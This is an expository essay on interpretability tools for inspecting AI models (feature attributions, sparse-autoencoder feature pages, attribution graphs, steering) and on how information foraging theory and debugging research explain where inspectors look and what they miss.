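# How researchers search, and misread, the tools used to inspect AI models

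## What do people look at when they inspect a model?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained models reach their outputs. A modern model computes with millions or billions of numbers set by a training algorithm, so no programmer can point to a line of code that accounts for a given decision. Some people inspect models to learn how the computation works. Others are auditors, who look for faults or unwanted behaviour, such as a lending model that relies on the wrong column of data or a chatbot that flatters its users.

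People almost always inspect a model through tools that turn part of its computation into a chart, a list of texts or a diagram, rather than by reading the numbers. Some of these tools also let them change a value and watch the output. A person's conclusions about a model therefore depend on how they search and read the tool, as well as on the model. There is a large technical literature on building such displays but much less research on how people use them, and most of the research on use concerns people who do not inspect models for a living.

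### One credit decision, three displays

The oldest displays in common use explain models that work on tables, with one row per person and one column per fact. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) trained a small neural network to score applications for a higher credit card limit from six such facts, and showed lay participants three kinds of explanation for a single decision. The example that follows uses their setting, but its applicant and figures are imaginary.

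Suppose the model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, the bank approves at 0.50 or above, and one applicant gets 0.35. Three inputs matter: she already uses 80% of her available credit, she has applied for credit several times this year, and she has a long credit history. SHAP, a widely used method of feature attribution, splits her score into one contribution per input:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i$$

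The prediction equals a base value plus the sum of the contributions. The base value $\phi_0$ is the model's average score over a reference group of applicants, here 0.60. Her credit use contributes −0.20, her recent applications −0.10 and her long history +0.05, so the prediction is 0.60 − 0.20 − 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.35.

The contributions come from a calculation that reveals the inputs one at a time, averages the model's output over the reference group for whatever is still hidden, and records how far the score moves at each step. If her credit use comes first, the average falls from 0.60 to 0.45, a drop of 0.15. If her recent applications come first, they bring the average to 0.55, and her credit use then takes it down to 0.30, a drop of 0.25. The order matters because the two inputs interact. SHAP averages over all possible orders, which gives −0.20 for credit use and, by the same arithmetic,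 −0.10 for the applications. (The credit history adds 0.05 wherever it comes in.)

The screen shows only a row of bars. The reference group and the interaction are hidden in the averages, so a reader who does not know about them has no cue to ask. The bar of −0.20 measures how far this applicant's credit use moved her score relative to other people. Readers often misread it as the score she would get after paying off half her debt.

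A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision. According to *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), good ones usually come from a search for the smallest change that would alter a bad outcome. Our applicant might learn that the bank would have approved her if she had been using 55% of her credit. Xuan and colleagues generated their counterfactuals with a method called growing spheres, which samples points further and further from the applicant until one of them gets the other decision. The applicant sees only that point, though other changes might have worked as well. Which change counts as smallest depends on how the designer weighs ten percentage points of credit use against one fewer application. Unless the designer rules it out, the search may also return a longer credit history, which she can't get right away.

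An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot shows how one prediction changes as one input varies and the rest stay fixed. Hers might fall from 0.72 at no credit use to 0.60 at 30%, 0.50 at 55% and 0.35 at 80%, then stay flat. The counterfactual is the point where this curve crosses the bank's cutoff. The plot varies only credit use, so the steepness of the curve can't show how credit use ranks against other inputs. It also assumes the other inputs stay fixed, but people who pay down debt usually change other things in their file.

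None of the three displays shows how well the model performs. Xuan and colleagues' network was correct about 73% of the time, but a reader could study every applicant's charts without learning this.

### Features inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a long list of numbers for every token, called its activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the computation these activations are part of. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the description.

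The obvious parts, individual neurons, decompose the network badly, because one neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a much longer vector $f$ and then reconstructs the original from it:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

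ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training rewards the SAE for reconstructing its input accurately and for leaving nearly all of $f$ at zero, so that each entry has some chance of standing for one concept. Researchers call each entry a feature (for models of tables, the word usually means an input column). *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined an SAE that turns 3,584 activations in one layer of the open model Gemma-2-9b into 16,384 features. Typically, under 1% of an SAE's features are active on any one input.

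After training, a feature has a number but no name. To find out what it represents, people open its feature page. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *circuit-tracer* how tool builders make these pages. The builders run a large collection of texts through the model, record where the feature fires and how strongly, and display a selection of the texts with the responsible words highlighted. The top-activating examples are usually the most informative. The page also lists the output tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. Readers then guess the feature's meaning from this evidence. In examples from Kim and colleagues, a feature that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" seems to be about mathematics, and one that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" seems to be about spelling mistakes.

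Most pages also have a short label, often written by a language model. SAEs commonly have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many for a person to read. Kim and colleagues note that studies with manual checks typically cover around a hundred features, and that users of Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, have to work out for themselves which of the thousands to look at.

The list includes only texts on which the feature fired, so a reader cannot see the texts that fit the label but did not activate the feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight features whose labels scored above 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability but which failed to fire on newly written passages meant to activate them. For three of the eight, the way the passages began may explain the failure. A feature page also does not show whether the model used the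 feature for anything on a given prompt.

Attribution graphs address that gap. To draw one, the software replaces parts of the model with a more readable stand-in built from transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that predict what a layer's neurons will output. It then computes how strongly each active feature directly affected every later one on a single prompt. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the candidate next tokens, and its edges show the strength of each direct effect. Error nodes represent whatever the stand-in failed to reproduce, and nobody can interpret them. The calculation doesn't explain why the model attended to particular words, so the graph often misses the features that directed the attention. Each graph also covers only one token of output. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, most current methods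 of this kind have the same limit, and behaviour that unfolds over a whole reply remains hard to trace.

The remaining tool, steering, changes the model, while the others only display it. The user raises or lowers an internal activation, runs the model again and compares the outputs.

### Reading the Dallas graph

Given the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a competent language model continues with "Austin". It might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised that the two cities go together. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a nearly identical prompt through Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) traced the prompt above through the much smaller Gemma-2-2B.

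Hanna and colleagues' interface has four panes. One shows the entire graph. Clicking a node fills a second pane with the nodes that most affect it and that it most affects, and a third with the node's feature page. The fourth shows only what the reader has pinned. So the tidy diagrams in published papers depend on a series of decisions that the software leaves to the person making them.

Unpruned graphs are illegible, so before opening any node, the user sets a threshold for how much of the total influence to keep. Patel and colleagues' Dallas graph has 42 features at a threshold of 0.4, and the graphs in their study have about 585 at 0.7.

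The graph has no marked starting point, but Patel and colleagues remark that human readers often search backward from the output. Here, they would start at "Austin" and ask what pushed the model towards it. Some nodes are easy to interpret, such as features whose main effect is to make the word "Austin" more likely, but others take judgement. For example, one Texas feature in Lindsey and colleagues' graph responds to text about law and government in Texas. They consider the legal side irrelevant to this prompt but grant that it could matter in another, so the name a reader gives the feature depends on the question they are trying to answer.

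Grouping works the same way. The reader gathers features that seem to mean one thing into a supernode and names it. Patel and colleagues had a language model do the grouping and told it to use the prompt to decide whether, for example, a feature for Oklahoma belonged with one for Texas. Neighbouring Southern states might merge while Texas stayed separate. They also compared the model's work with 15 graphs that people had annotated. The people had put about 34 features per graph into six or seven supernodes. The language model, given every feature in the pruned graph, sorted about 208 into about eight. The number of supernodes was similar, but the people had left out far more features.

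In Lindsey and colleagues' finished diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "say Austin". Their graph also contains direct connections from Dallas features to Austin features, so the memorised shortcut operates alongside the two-step route. A reader who stopped after finding the two steps would have an accurate but incomplete explanation.

After settling on their labels and groups, they tested the diagram by steering. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, had little effect on "say a capital", and made the model name other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas group matters to the answer, but weaker evidence that "Texas" is the right label, because steering acts on everything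 the features represent, including anything the label misses. The experimenter also chooses how strongly to steer, and some swaps to places that are not US states needed stronger steering.

Patel and colleagues estimate that fully annotating one graph takes one to two researcher-hours. The figure comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who offer it as an impression of their own work. They say that when the method succeeds, a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has a clear overall picture within one to two hours, with validation taking additional time. Nobody seems to have timed a sample of annotators. The developers got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the average time spent per useful graph is presumably higher. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes printing out the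 activations for the Dallas prompt and annotating them by hand over several days.

### Three tasks, and the people studied

"Understanding an explanation" can mean several things, and studies often mix them. A person may understand the display, such as knowing that −0.20 is relative to a reference group. A person may understand the model well enough to predict how it would score the next applicant. Or a person may find a fault, such as a column recorded in the wrong units. Xuan and colleagues point out that testing people on the model's behaviour, or on catching its errors, does not establish whether they read the explanation correctly. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, someone might read every bar correctly and miss the bad column, or misread the bars and still catch it because the chart looks odd.

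In an experiment reported in *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), 61 people without AI training used one of two tools to learn about language models. PatchLens displays a model's intermediate guesses in a grid and lets users drag one into another prompt, while Transformer Explainer is a visual guide to the architecture. On a 13-question test about how such models work, the PatchLens group averaged 7.44 and the other group 8.66, a gap too uncertain to settle which tool taught more. Their written comments differed more clearly. In the PatchLens group, 35% mentioned trouble operating the interface and 10% mentioned trouble with jargon or missing background. In the other group, the figures were 10% and 45%. The comments were brief, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that groups with similar test scores can face quite different obstacles, including learning to use the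 display itself.

These were beginners, like most of the people researchers have watched. Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine lay people and tested 316 more online. Lincroft and colleagues' earlier trials involved 23 philosophy graduate students, and the MIT Media Lab's *Neural Transparency* tested an interface for non-technical users on 80 people. Evidence about professionals comes mostly from self-reports. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) draws on 22 interview sessions with industry practitioners, and *Position* (2026), which argues for firmer foundations in explainability research, uses a survey of 43 researchers and practitioners. In some recent work, the users are AI agents. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gave agents interpretability tools, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) studies an agent that proposes three to five hypotheses in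 each round and then designs experiments to test them.

Researchers have rarely observed specialists directly. Kim and colleagues' case study involved three domain experts, who used a system the team had built. For now, most claims about how specialists inspect models are inferred from studies of lay people, data scientists or programmers. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement, so specialists' habits affect the field's findings.

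Northeastern University's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research*, dated 3 November 2025, invites researchers who use mechanistic interpretability to a 15 to 30 minute interview about their projects, their perceptions of the techniques and their "pain points". The team appears to have published no results from it by early December 2026. Three of its four investigators also wrote *PatchLens* (November 2026), which reports no interviews with interpretability researchers. Any results will record what researchers remember and choose to mention about their work, which may differ from what they do when they inspect a graph.

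## How does information foraging theory explain where a person looks next?

An attribution graph can contain several hundred features, and an auditor with only an afternoon available will open only some of them. Information foraging theory models how people make such choices. It assumes that people look for information the way biologists assume animals look for food, trying to gain as much as they can for the time and effort they put in. Pirolli and Card developed an early version in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (1995), which analyses people browsing a large document collection. They presented the full theory in *Information foraging* (1999), with separate models for how people judge a lead, how long they stay with it and which leads they ignore.

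### Predators, prey and patches

Information foraging theory takes its terms from ecology. The person searching is the predator, and the information they want is the prey. Prey tends to be clustered in patches, such as web pages or files. Searching within a patch takes little effort, but moving to another takes time. People move between patches along links, and the words or pictures near a link are cues to what lies behind it. Information scent is a person's estimate, based on these cues, of how useful the destination will be. Lawrance, Bogart and colleagues adapted these terms to debugging in *How Programmers Debug, Revisited*. They point out that cues are on the screen, while scent exists only in the searcher's head. Two people can therefore get different scents from the same label.

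According to *A theory of how developers seek information* (Henley, 2021), the predator can always keep foraging in the current patch, follow a link to another, or enrich the environment. Enriching means changing the surroundings so that later foraging is more productive. For example, a programmer might bookmark a line of code, or run a text search, which creates a new patch of results. Enriching takes effort before it returns anything, but the nine professional programmers in *The whats and hows of programmers' foraging diets* (2013) did more of it than the researchers had expected.

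A predator also has to decide what to ignore. The diet model ranks each kind of item by its profitability, which is the expected gain divided by the time needed to handle it. The predator should accept a lower-ranked kind only if its profitability is at least the rate of gain from searching for and handling the better kinds alone. Suppose a searcher finds a good report after every two minutes of searching, and each report gives three units of value for one minute of reading. That makes one unit a minute. A forum thread that gives two units for four minutes of reading yields only half a unit a minute, so the searcher should skip every thread, however many there are. If each good report takes nine minutes to find, the rate from reports alone falls to 0.3 units a minute, and every thread becomes worth reading. Pirolli and Card give the example of junk mail that isn't worth reading, which stays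 that way however much of it arrives.

Pirolli (1997), in *Computational Models of Information Scent-Following in a Very Large Browsable Text Collection*, compared a rough version of this model with the choices of people using Scatter/Gather, a browser that sorted 742,833 documents into clusters and summarised each with a few typical words and titles. Users opened more clusters when the topic had many relevant documents (an average of 865 for the easy topics and 56 for the hard ones). The model predicted this difference, and its estimate of the number of clusters opened was within about 25% of the actual number.

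### How scent becomes a number

If scent is in the searcher's head, a researcher can only estimate it. Two methods are common, and both work on words.

The first measures association. Fu and Pirolli (2007), in *SNIF-ACT*, built a computer simulation of people navigating the web. In its simplest form, the scent of a link $L$ for someone with goal $G$ is

$$\text{scent}(G, L) = \sum_{i \in G} \sum_{j \in L} W_j \, S_{ji}$$

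Here $i$ runs over the words of the goal, $j$ runs over the words of the link, $W_j$ is the attention the reader pays to a word, and $S_{ji}$ is how strongly word $j$ suggests word $i$. The strength is very close to a standard statistic, pointwise mutual information:

$$S_{ji} \approx \log \frac{P(i, j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

The strength of association between two words is measured by comparing how often they occur near each other with how often they would if they were unrelated. Fu and Pirolli's example is a person who wants "medical treatments for cancer" and sees a link containing "cell", "patient", "dose" and "beam". As an invented illustration, suppose "medical" appears in 2% of text passages and "patient" in 1%. By chance, both would appear in 0.02% of passages. If both actually appear in 0.1%, five times as many, the strength is the natural logarithm of 5, or about 1.6. An unrelated pair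 would score zero. Attention shrinks as the link gets longer, so a link can't gain a strong scent just by having more words. Beyond about 20 words, extra words add almost nothing.

The other method measures similarity. Lawrance and colleagues compared the text of a bug report with the words around each link in the code. They gave a word more weight if it was frequent in one file and rare in the others, then computed the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights. The result is 1 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they have no words in common. The measure is easy to compute but misses synonyms. For an auditor looking for "flattery", the label "excessive praise" would have no scent by this measure but a good deal by the association method.

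Fu and Pirolli took their word statistics from large text collections rather than from the behaviour of the people they were modelling, so the simulation could predict clicks without any click data. They tested it first on detailed recordings of eight people, which Card, Pirolli and colleagues had made to show how strongly scent affects the path people take, and then on 74 users. Both groups were ordinary web users working on unfamiliar questions. The simulation matched their choices better than a model based only on a link's position on the page. But position mattered too, so Fu and Pirolli changed the second version to evaluate links one at a time and click once something was good enough, a strategy economists call satisficing. This implies that people may click a mediocre link near the top without reaching a better one further down.

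### When to leave

The patch model deals with time. Its main quantity is the rate of gain. DRDC (2014), Canada's defence research agency, explains it in a report on military intelligence analysts as the total value gained, divided by the time spent between patches plus the time spent within them. For one kind of patch,

$$R(t) = \frac{g(t)}{t_{between} + t}$$

where $t$ is the time spent in each patch and $g(t)$ is the value gained by then. Usually $g$ rises quickly at first and then flattens. Pirolli and Card suspected that this holds for most information tasks, partly because relevant documents repeat one another.

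The best time to leave is the one that makes $R$ as large as possible. Setting the derivative of $R$ to zero gives

$$g'(t) = \frac{g(t)}{t_{between} + t}$$

The left side is the current rate of gain from the patch, and the right side is the average rate over the whole trip, including travel. This is the marginal value theorem, which the biologist Eric Charnov published in 1976. A predator should leave a patch when its current rate of gain has fallen to the best average rate available. If patches differ, the same cut-off applies to all of them, so the predator stays longer in rich ones and leaves poor ones early.

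Take a patch with $g(t) = 10(1 - e^{-t/5})$, with $t$ in minutes. It holds ten units of value, and a reader gets half of them in the first three and a half minutes. Suppose it takes two minutes to get from one patch to the next. Someone who leaves each patch after one minute gains 1.8 units every three minutes, or 0.60 a minute. Someone who stays eight minutes gets 0.80 a minute. The theorem puts the optimum where

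$$e^{t/5} = 1 + \frac{t_{between} + t}{5}$$

which gives a stay of about 3.9 minutes and a rate of 0.92. If moving takes ten minutes instead of two, the best stay is about 7.5 minutes and the rate falls to 0.44. If moving still takes two minutes but the patch pays out twice as fast, the best stay drops to 2.6 minutes. So people should stay longer when travel is expensive and leave sooner when a patch is well organised.

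A person who stays 7.5 minutes when 3.9 would be best loses only about 11% of the achievable rate. People therefore gain little from exact timing, and an experimenter would do better to test the direction of the effect than to test for the exact minute.

A person who leaves a source at the right time can still miss an answer it contains. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) uses the theory to interpret how blind people look for technical help on accessibility forums and from generative AI. The forums often gave poor cues and took a lot of effort to search with a screen reader. Users tended to switch to another source when the current one seemed to be yielding less, even if it contained what they needed.

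### From web pages to feature pages

Applying information foraging theory to model inspection is an inference, because the evidence for the theory comes mainly from people browsing documents, websites and code. Its terms apply easily enough to model inspection.

| Term | For a programmer, following Lawrance and colleagues and Henley | For an auditor (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Predator | The programmer | The auditor |
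| Prey | Whatever the programmer must know to fix the bug | The cause of the model's behaviour, and any clue to it |
| Patch | A method, a file, a program's output | A feature page |
| Cue | Words near a link | A feature's label |
| Link | A method call that opens the method's definition | An edge in an attribution graph |
| Enrichment | Searching, bookmarking | Pinning nodes, pruning the graph, building a supernode |

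Prey is the part of the theory that fits model auditing least well. A programmer can usually run the program and see whether the bug is gone, but an auditor who finds a plausible feature may have found the cause, part of the cause or something that merely accompanies it. The auditor therefore has a harder time knowing when to stop searching.

Information foraging theory predicts that a wrong but vivid label will attract more visitors than a correct but dull one, because people choose a page by its cues before they see its contents. An experimenter could test this by showing the same feature pages to two groups, swapping some of the labels and counting how often people open each page. If the theory holds, people will first open the pages whose labels best match their goal, whatever the pages contain. Attribution graphs allow a harder test, because their edges also show how strong an effect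 is. It would be useful to know whether auditors follow a strong edge to a feature labelled "punctuation" or a weak one to a feature labelled "deception". The theory also predicts that visitors will leave quickly once they see that the examples don't fit the label. It doesn't explain why someone would instead read the examples in a way that makes them fit.

A second prediction is that slow tools make people stay longer with poor leads. Suppose an occasional page in the example above holds only four units instead of ten, and at first yields 0.8 units a minute. With two minutes between pages, the average rate is 0.92 units a minute, so the auditor should leave the poor page at once. With ten minutes between pages, because each new graph has to load or a colleague has to run the job, the average is 0.44, and the auditor should stay for almost three minutes. Adding a delay to a tool would test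 this prediction. The prediction also makes it harder to diagnose premature fixation from how long someone stays on a page, since a person who lingers over a dead end in a slow tool may be using their time sensibly.

The theory also predicts that the order of examples affects when a reader leaves. Feature pages typically put the strongest examples first, so a reader should get most of the apparent value early and then leave. Leaving early loses little when the tenth example repeats the first nine, but an auditor may miss weaker examples that would have overturned the label. The gain from those examples comes late and all at once, so a reader who judges the page by its current rate of gain has no warning of it. The diet model also predicts that auditors will skip all vaguely labelled features as long as clearer ones are plentiful, even in a graph where most features are vaguely labelled.

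*From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (2026) makes related proposals about explanation interfaces in general. It suggests that users look for the overall structure first, that a specific uncertainty then determines which explanation they open, and that familiarity and reading effort affect when they will open more. These are hypotheses for others to test with interface logs.

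### Watching people watch an "AI"

*Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (Penney, Dodge and colleagues, 2017) applied the theory to people trying to understand an AI system. StarCraft is a war game in which players gather resources, build bases and fight in real time. The researchers recruited 20 undergraduates at a US university who had played it for at least ten hours. They excluded computer science students because they wanted people who knew the game but not the technology. The students worked in pairs, talking aloud as they watched a 16-minute recording of a match. They tried to understand the AI's decisions and write down the ones that mattered most to the outcome. They could pause, rewind, move around the map and open menus that showed what each player was building.

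The researchers couldn't find a program that played well enough, so they used human professionals for both players and told the students that one was an AI with some flaws. The students generally believed it. The study therefore shows how people investigate behaviour that they attribute to a machine, without access to anything inside it.

Earlier research had found that users of intelligent systems mostly want to know why a system did or didn't do something. But in the study by Penney and colleagues, over 70% of the 202 questions the students asked aloud were about what was happening, and only 10% were about why. The students wanted to know which units a player was building, when a building had gone up, or what was going on in some corner of the map. Two of the ten pairs asked 140 of the questions, so the percentages largely reflect those four people. However, the study also looked at two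 matches with professional commentators, and about half of the explanations in those matches also answered a "what" question. About half of the students' "why" questions came up because something had surprised them.

Finding answers took navigation, time and mental effort. One pair made seven moves around the map to find out what a player was building, which a menu would have shown in two clicks. The pairs took between 21 and 61 minutes to go through the 16-minute match, and those who rewound most took longest. Keeping track of events was also mentally demanding. "There's just so much happening all at once," one student said. Pairs that tried to save effort by following one line of events and ignoring the rest missed information.

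Eight of the ten pairs listed the founding of new bases among the key decisions, and each of those eight did so at least three times. The match had eight such events, and only one pair noted them all. Penney and colleagues looked at what the other pairs had been doing at the time and attributed the misses to "distractor cues", which are eye-catching signs that lead to information of little value. In eight of the nine cases they identified, the pair had been watching soldiers who were fighting or looked about to fight. Having too much to watch can't be the whole explanation, because some pairs missed a new base in the second minute, when there were only 13 objects in the game. Students also called scouting critical, but they almost stopped noting it once the fighting began, although the players kept doing it.

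This fits the prediction about vivid labels but only weakly supports the theory as a whole. Penney and colleagues used foraging terms to sort what they saw. They didn't compute the scent of any cue beforehand or compare the length of visits with what the marginal value theorem predicts. They also had to infer that a pair would have wanted to record a base it left out. The recording kept playing unless someone paused it, so a cue that a pair ignored might soon disappear, whereas an attribution graph is static. On the other hand, Penney and colleagues contrast StarCraft, where searchers face many short paths, with program code, where they face a few long ones. A large attribution graph seems to combine both difficulties, with hundreds of nodes to choose from and several steps between the output and an answer.

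### What if people misjudge the gains?

Charnov's rule requires a forager to compare the current patch with the average of all the others. Eliassen (2009) questions how a forager can know that average, or even its own current rate when food arrives at random. Animals must learn the average or be born with some expectation of it. Hutchinson, Wilke and Todd (2008) note that the rule is optimal only for a forager that has already learnt how the prey is distributed. An auditor opening the first graph from a new model has not yet learnt how the useful information is distributed.

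Pirolli and Card had dealt with a general form of this objection in 1995. They wrote that a model of the optimum describes what would be advantageous in an environment, and does not assume people with perfect information and unlimited powers of calculation. Real people satisfice, which Pirolli and Card treat as optimising locally with limited resources and imperfect knowledge. Henley gives the resulting rule. If a predator knew the true value $v$ and cost $c$ of each option, they would pick the largest $v/c$. They don't, so they pick the option with the largest

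$$\frac{E(v)}{E(c)}$$

the expected value divided by the expected cost. Scent is what supplies these expectations, and experience corrects them. Fu and Pirolli's simulated user, for instance, decides when to leave a page partly by how good the previous pages were.

These expectations can be very inaccurate. In *Foraging and navigations, fundamentally* (2016), Piorkowski, Henley and colleagues found that more than half of software developers' navigation choices produced less value than the developers had predicted, and nearly 40% took more effort. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) argues on psychological grounds that people overvalue AI explanations that seem to give them control, even when they can't act on them, and undervalue information about failures when they believe the system is reliable.

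The revised theory is consistent with all of this, but if any visit to a useless page can count as a response to high expected value, the theory can explain any path after the fact without being able to predict it. It can be proved wrong only if researchers determine what people expect independently of what they choose, either by calculating scent from the text, as Fu and Pirolli did, or by asking people what they expect before they click. The StarCraft study did neither when it classed a cue as a distractor.

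The argument that people learn from experience is also weaker for auditors than for web users. Someone looking for a train time knows within seconds whether a page had it. DRDC remarks that intelligence analysts rarely get feedback on their work, because the outcome becomes known only long afterwards. Auditors are probably more like the analysts. An auditor who follows a misleading label to a plausible feature and stops there will think the label was worth following.

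## Do programmers hunting a bug follow hypotheses or cues?

A programmer fixing a bug in a large program has to choose which code to read, and researchers who have watched programmers disagree about what guides the choice. In the older view, programmers form hypotheses about the program and then look for code that would confirm or refute them. Lawrance and colleagues argued in 2013 that information scent and the layout of links can predict where programmers go without reference to hypotheses. The answer affects what a tool builder should change when searches go wrong. Clearer labels and shorter paths should help programmers following poor cues, but may do little for those testing a mistaken hypothesis.

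### Debugging as a series of guesses

Brooks set out one version of the older view in 1983. A programmer starts with a primary hypothesis about what the whole program does. It is too general to check against the code, so the programmer forms narrower hypotheses about parts of the program, until some are specific enough to confirm from particular lines. Familiar patterns in the code, which Brooks called beacons, help confirm them. For example, code that swaps two values inside nested loops is probably sorting a list. Letovsky added in 1986 that hypotheses can also start from the code, as when a programmer sees an unfamiliar variable and guesses what it is for.

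Both theories came from studies of programs printed on paper and short enough to read from beginning to end. Vans, von Mayrhauser and Somlo (1999), in *Program understanding behavior during corrective maintenance of large-scale software*, looked for the same behaviour in ordinary maintenance work. They observed four professionals debugging real products of at least 40,000 lines, in think-aloud sessions that typically lasted two hours. The programmers voiced 206 hypotheses, of which they confirmed 83, rejected 30 and abandoned 93. The abandoned hypotheses include those a programmer decided weren't worth checking and those he never mentioned again.

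One programmer tracing a bug in client/server code began with the idea that the server was handling addresses wrongly, then worked down through dozens of narrower guesses. He pursued one guess about the cause of the error for 104 recorded actions before abandoning it, and took no action on others. Vans and colleagues suggest that experienced programmers may produce many possible answers and pursue only the most promising. The study supports the idea that hypotheses drive the work, but not Brooks's view that programmers rarely abandon them.

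### Ten programmers and a newsreader

Lawrance and colleagues recruited 12 professional programmers at IBM and analysed the sessions of ten, because one session was a pilot and one recording failed. The programmers worked on RSSOwl, a news feed reader with about 80,000 lines of code, which was new to them. Each spent up to an hour on each of two real bug reports. One reported that some headlines showed raw HTML codes instead of the characters they stood for. The other asked for a missing feature, a way to delete news items by age. The researchers wanted to see how people moved around the code, so they chose bugs that they expected nobody to finish in an hour.

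The programmers thought aloud while the researchers watched remotely and messaged them to keep talking if they fell silent. The researchers then classified the programmers' statements. A statement counted as about scent if the speaker described what to look for, found a promising sign or lost one. It counted as about a hypothesis if the speaker formed, changed, confirmed or abandoned an explicit idea about where the bug was or how to fix it. The raters agreed on 97% of the classifications.

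Programmers made on average 4.14 times as many statements about scent as about hypotheses, and every programmer made more statements about scent on both bugs. They formed few new hypotheses, sometimes only one or two per bug, and far more often changed the ones they had. Lawrance and colleagues found a similar imbalance in an older collection of 78 programmers' stories about their own bugs. In 27 cases the programmers had gathered information with only a rough idea of what they were looking for, and in four they had run controlled experiments.

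The ratio depends heavily on what counts as a hypothesis. Vans and colleagues included any guess about what code does, how it does it or why it exists. By their count, the four maintainers generated 206 hypotheses and made only 71 explicit decisions about which code to examine next. Those decisions are not the same as statements about scent, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But if someone guessed aloud that a variable held the date, Vans and colleagues would have counted that as a hypothesis, while it might not have counted as one in the other study.

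Programmers can also mix hypotheses and cues when they talk. One of the IBM programmers found a method called getTitle and said "GetTitle, there we go!", which the researchers classed as gaining scent. He immediately added that this was the problem and that the title needed turning into HTML, which they classed as changing a hypothesis. They classed his next remark, about how to test whether the text was HTML, as seeking scent again. All three remarks seem to belong to one train of thought. Lawrance and colleagues also acknowledge that people may find it easier to talk about scent than about hypotheses, because scent goes with visible actions.

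### How PFIS predicts the next location

The second part of the case for cues is a working model called PFIS (Programmer Flow by Information Scent). *Using Information Scent to Model the Dynamic Foraging Behavior of Programmers* (Lawrance, Bellamy and colleagues, 2008) adapted it from an algorithm that predicts how visitors move through a website.

PFIS first maps the program. Each package, class, method and variable becomes a node, and each route that takes one click becomes a link. The software then collects the words near each link, splitting names such as getFeedTitle into "get", "feed" and "title", and scores their similarity to the bug report. Next, it turns the scores of all the links leaving a node into shares that add up to 1. A link's share is the estimated chance that a programmer at that node will follow it. Finally, PFIS places an imaginary crowd of programmers at the starting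 point and moves them along the links, round after round:

$$A(t) = \alpha \, P \, A(t-1) + E$$

$A(t)$ lists the activation of every node after round $t$, $P$ holds the shares, $E$ marks the starting point, and $\alpha$ allows for people who follow no link. The final activations, scaled to sum to 1, estimate how likely a programmer is to visit each place.

Suppose the programmer with the report about garbled headlines starts in a method that loads a feed. It links to three methods: one that reads titles (similarity 0.30), one that stores the feed's address (0.15) and one that closes a tab (0.05). Their shares of the total similarity are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With $\alpha$ at 0.85, they have activations of 0.51, 0.255 and 0.085 after one round. If the title method links only to a method that converts HTML codes, this fourth method receives 0.85 × 0.51, or about 0.43, in the next round. It now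 ranks above the method that stores the feed's address, although it is two clicks from the start.

*Modeling Programmer Navigation* (2011), by Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues, describes a later version in which each word has its own node, connected to every piece of code that contains it. The software gives an activation of 1 to the method on the screen and to each word of the bug report, and 0 to everything else. Activation then spreads along the connections in two rounds. In the first round, only words can receive it, so it passes from the current method to the words in that method. In the second, only pieces of code can receive it. The software then ranks the methods the programmer could know about by their activation, and the top-ranked ones are its predictions. The graph still includes the links between pieces of code, so both wording and layout affect the ranking.

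Both versions treat the bug report as a fixed statement of what the programmer wants. *Reactive information foraging for evolving goals* (2010) introduced a variant for goals that change during the search and tested it on seven months of programmers' everyday navigation.

### How good are the predictions?

Lawrance and colleagues first compared three sources of words for predicting the next file a programmer would open: the bug report, what the programmer had just said about scent, and what the programmer had just said about a hypothesis. They ranked the possible files only by how similar their text was to those words. The file the programmer opened next ranked about 50 places higher on average with the bug report than with either kind of speech.

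This is weak evidence against hypotheses, because spoken scent did just as badly. Programmers leave many of their hypotheses unspoken, and they say things like "Where is that?", which contain no useful words for a word-matching program. The result is a good reason to build tools that use the bug report, which software can read, but it can't show that the programmers' unspoken ideas had no influence on where they went.

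The researchers compared PFIS with simple similarity to the bug report. PFIS ranked the true destination about 22 places higher on the broken feature, but about 15 places lower on the missing feature. They suspect that different kinds of task need different versions of the model. A request for a new feature describes code that nobody has written yet, so the cues may not lead to a clear destination.

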